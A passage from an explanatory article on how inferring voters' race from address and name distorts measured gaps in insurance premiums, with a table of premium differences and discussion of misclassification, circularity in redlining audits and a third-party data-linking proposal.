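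| Average monthly premium compared with white voters | Reported race | Effect of mixing groups alone | Inferred race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | +$2.04 | +$1.68 | +$1.77 |
| Black | +$2.66 | +$1.71 | +$3.42 |
| Hispanic | +$3.55 | +$2.52 | +$3.32 |

The middle column shows the result if each voter paid the average for their reported group and the auditor then sorted voters by inferred race. Of those labelled Black, 22 percent were white, and the other errors were smaller, so the amount this group paid above the white average fell from $2.66 to $2.08. Of those labelled white, 11 percent were Black, which helped to raise that group's average by $0.37. The measured gap was therefore $1.71, about a third too small. Xin and colleagues proved that such mixing must reduce the variation between groups if the errors in each direction balance. Here they balanced only roughly, with 140,000 Black voters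 labelled white and 82,000 white voters labelled Black.

With actual premiums, however, using inferred race overstated the gap between Black and white voters by 29 percent. The gap was still too large after controls for age, gender and local income, poverty and unemployment ($2.27 instead of $1.74). For every 100 Black voters that a zip code had beyond the statewide share, the method's overcount of Black voters rose by about 22. (The paper defines the miscount with the opposite sign, but its reported averages fit only this reading.) The method is more likely to label white voters as Black in mostly Black areas, and Black voters as white in mostly white areas. The inferred groups therefore differ more than the real groups in where they live and in the prices charged there.

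The upward error may be smaller in real portfolios. Premiums in this dataset vary only by zip code, age and gender, so location matters more than it would if prices also reflected each person's driving record and credit.

The method is also circular for a redlining audit, because the auditor uses addresses to guess race and then tests whether address stands in for race. This tends to exaggerate the association λ between location and group, which affects the coefficient shift. The Illinois audit classifies whole zip codes instead of guessing individuals' race, so it cannot compare Black and white residents of the same area.

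Xin and colleagues advise treating audits based on inferred race as a diagnostic tool rather than a definitive measure of discrimination. They point to a British government proposal under which a trusted third party would hold people's self-reported race and link it to companies' records without showing it to the companies.
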